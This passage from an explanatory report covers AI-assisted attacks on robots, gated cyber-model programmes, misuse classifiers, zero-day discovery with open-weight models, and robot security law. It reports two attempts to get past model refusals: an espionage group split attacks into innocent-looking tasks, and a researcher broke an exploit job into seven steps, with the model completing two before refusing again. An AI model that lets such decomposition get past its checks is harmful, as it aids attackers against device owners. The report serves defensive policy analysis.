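AI companies can give defenders a longer head start by limiting who may use a model. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access for security professionals. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, while Daybreak Red also allows simulated attacks. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Red customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. Shao reports that Anthropic and Google have similar programmes, called Glasswing and Fairwind. Fairwind gives approved defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon without its usual restrictions on cyber work.

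OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse fewer security tasks, so it relies more on vetting customers and spotting misuse. A stolen account with access to these models would therefore be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary account.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that such programmes protect companies that can afford them but not the independent maintainers whose code those companies use. This is a fair concern for robots, which contain a lot of open-source code. The credits and OpenAI's expansion of Daybreak Blue to individual researchers may reduce the gap. O'Shei's claim that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it is less convincing, because Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in Firefox but almost never managed to exploit them. An AI developer can therefore reduce risk by restricting models that are unusually good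 at building exploits, even if weaker models that can find flaws remain on sale.

### Misuse filters and Anthropic's pause

For models on general sale, companies use misuse classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its own classifiers weren't good enough. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers.

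Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve alignment and protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who stole those files could run the model without filters or vetting.

The release pause is costly, which suggests that Anthropic takes the danger seriously. But it covers only new models, so an attacker can still use the models that Anthropic already sells, or those of another company.

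Requests about robots are also hard to filter, because many useful ones look the same whether they come from an owner or a thief. The DJI Romo case, for example, began when an owner wanted help steering his own vacuum cleaner. A filter strict enough to block that request would also stop people from repairing or modifying machines they own. The Chinese espionage group in Anthropic's 2025 case exploited the same ambiguity by splitting its attacks into small tasks that looked innocent.

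### Zero-days from ordinary and open-weight models

In an article published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the security researcher Niels Provos questions how much these limits can achieve. He argues that the ability to find zero-days depends heavily on the harness and is not limited to restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

In Provos's harness, IronCurtain, one agent directs the others but never reads the code being examined. It works from a journal in which the agents record what they have tried, so each agent can start fresh without losing earlier results. The agents first test a suspected flaw on a single function, then on several components, and only then on the whole program.

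Provos first tried the method on a 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. The flaw was in code that Provos had added to the OpenBSD operating system in 1998. The result is weak evidence that the agents can discover flaws, because Provos pointed them at the right code and gave one of them considerable help with the final tests.

The later results are stronger. The harness found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one project, it used GLM 5.1 to find a memory flaw that had been there for 18 years and to produce a test confirming it. GLM 5.1 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, so anyone can download and run it. Provos hasn't named the projects because their maintainers are still working on fixes, so outsiders can't yet check the details. The article also doesn't give a success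 rate.

| Model | Access | Text processed per investigation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial | 10 million tokens | $150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial | 10 million tokens | $30 |
| GLM 5.1 | Open-weight | 27 million tokens | Similar to Sonnet |

(A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

These results undermine any plan that relies on keeping zero-day discovery away from attackers. But the model still matters. In OpenAI's Linux test, a newer model made a large difference with the same harness, and Provos agrees that a better model gets more out of a harness. Provos also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, to work out how serious the flaw GLM found was.

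That model refused to build a complete exploit. When Provos divided the job into seven smaller steps, it carried out two and then refused to continue. The refusal stopped an expert who was trying to get around it, although the two completed steps gave enough evidence to rate the flaw as severe. Provos complains that such refusals slow down defenders, while a well-funded attacker can use an open-weight model without any restrictions. Both points seem right. A company's safeguards can hold back only people who depend on that company's models.

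Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether an AI system can be misused for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This is much less true of open-weight models, because the user controls the computer and can retrain the model to stop refusing. To run a capable one, a criminal would still have to rent or buy powerful hardware, or use a hosting company that could close the account. Provos used GLM 5.1 on Z.AI's servers, and a smaller model that might have run on an ordinary workstation couldn't operate the harness.

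Limiting access to the strongest models therefore gives defenders about as much time as open-weight models take to catch up. That time matters most for attacks that need difficult exploits, such as those against well-defended robots. It does little to protect a robot with an open service or a shared password, because older and weaker models can already attack it.

### What the law requires of robot makers

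Product-security law can require makers to improve their robots' security, which restricting access to models does not do. The law firm Baker McKenzie argues in an article about the DJI Romo case that regulation does more good than customer lawsuits because it gives companies a clear minimum to meet. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California have each set such a minimum, but their coverage differs widely.

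The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest of these rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

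The duty applies once a flaw has been used in an attack, so a maker doesn't have to report one that only a researcher or an AI agent has found. SharkNinja probably wouldn't have had to report its flaw, since there is no public evidence that criminals used it. The reports will help authorities respond to attacks, but they won't show how many dangerous flaws makers already know about.

The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They will also have to provide free security updates, normally for at least five years, and install them automatically by default where appropriate. The Act treats a maker's cloud service as part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions, so the law should cover missing ownership checks like those at Shark and DJI.

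Robots put on the market before that date are exempt from most of these requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them later, but the reporting duty still covers them. Owners could therefore keep using millions of older devices without any right to updates under the Act.

The UK's rules have applied since 29 April 2024. They ban universal default passwords on consumer devices, so each device must have its own password or let the user set one. Makers must also publish a contact for vulnerability reports and say how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. The password ban would cover a consumer robot with a default password like the Go1's, but not a server that fails to check ownership. It probably would not cover UniPwn's shared secret either, because that was a key built into the firmware, not a password.

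In the United States, California's SB-327 has required "reasonable" security features on connected devices since 2020. A device that people can log in to from outside its local network satisfies the law if it has a unique password or makes the user set new login details before first use. The law doesn't require updates, and ordinary customers can't sue under it. A 2020 federal law sets security standards for connected devices that government agencies buy. Baker McKenzie also points to industry rules, such as the Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, and to general powers against unfair or deceptive business practices.

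| Law | Robots it reaches | Main gaps for robots |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected home and industrial robots sold in the EU | Robots sold before December 2027, for most duties; products made only for defence; medical devices, cars and certified aircraft, which have their own rules |
| UK product-security rules | Connected consumer robots | Robots made only for industry; medical devices; flaws other than default passwords |
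| California SB-327 | Connected robots sold in California, for home or work | No duty to provide updates; "reasonable" leaves room for dispute |
| US federal purchasing law | Robots that federal agencies buy or control | Robots in homes and private companies |

A military version of the Vision 60 could fall outside the EU Act, although a hacked one may be more dangerous than any home robot. The Act will also be difficult to enforce for cheap robots that customers order directly from a small company abroad. If the maker goes out of business, its customers lose their updates even if the law requires them, because nobody is left to write them.
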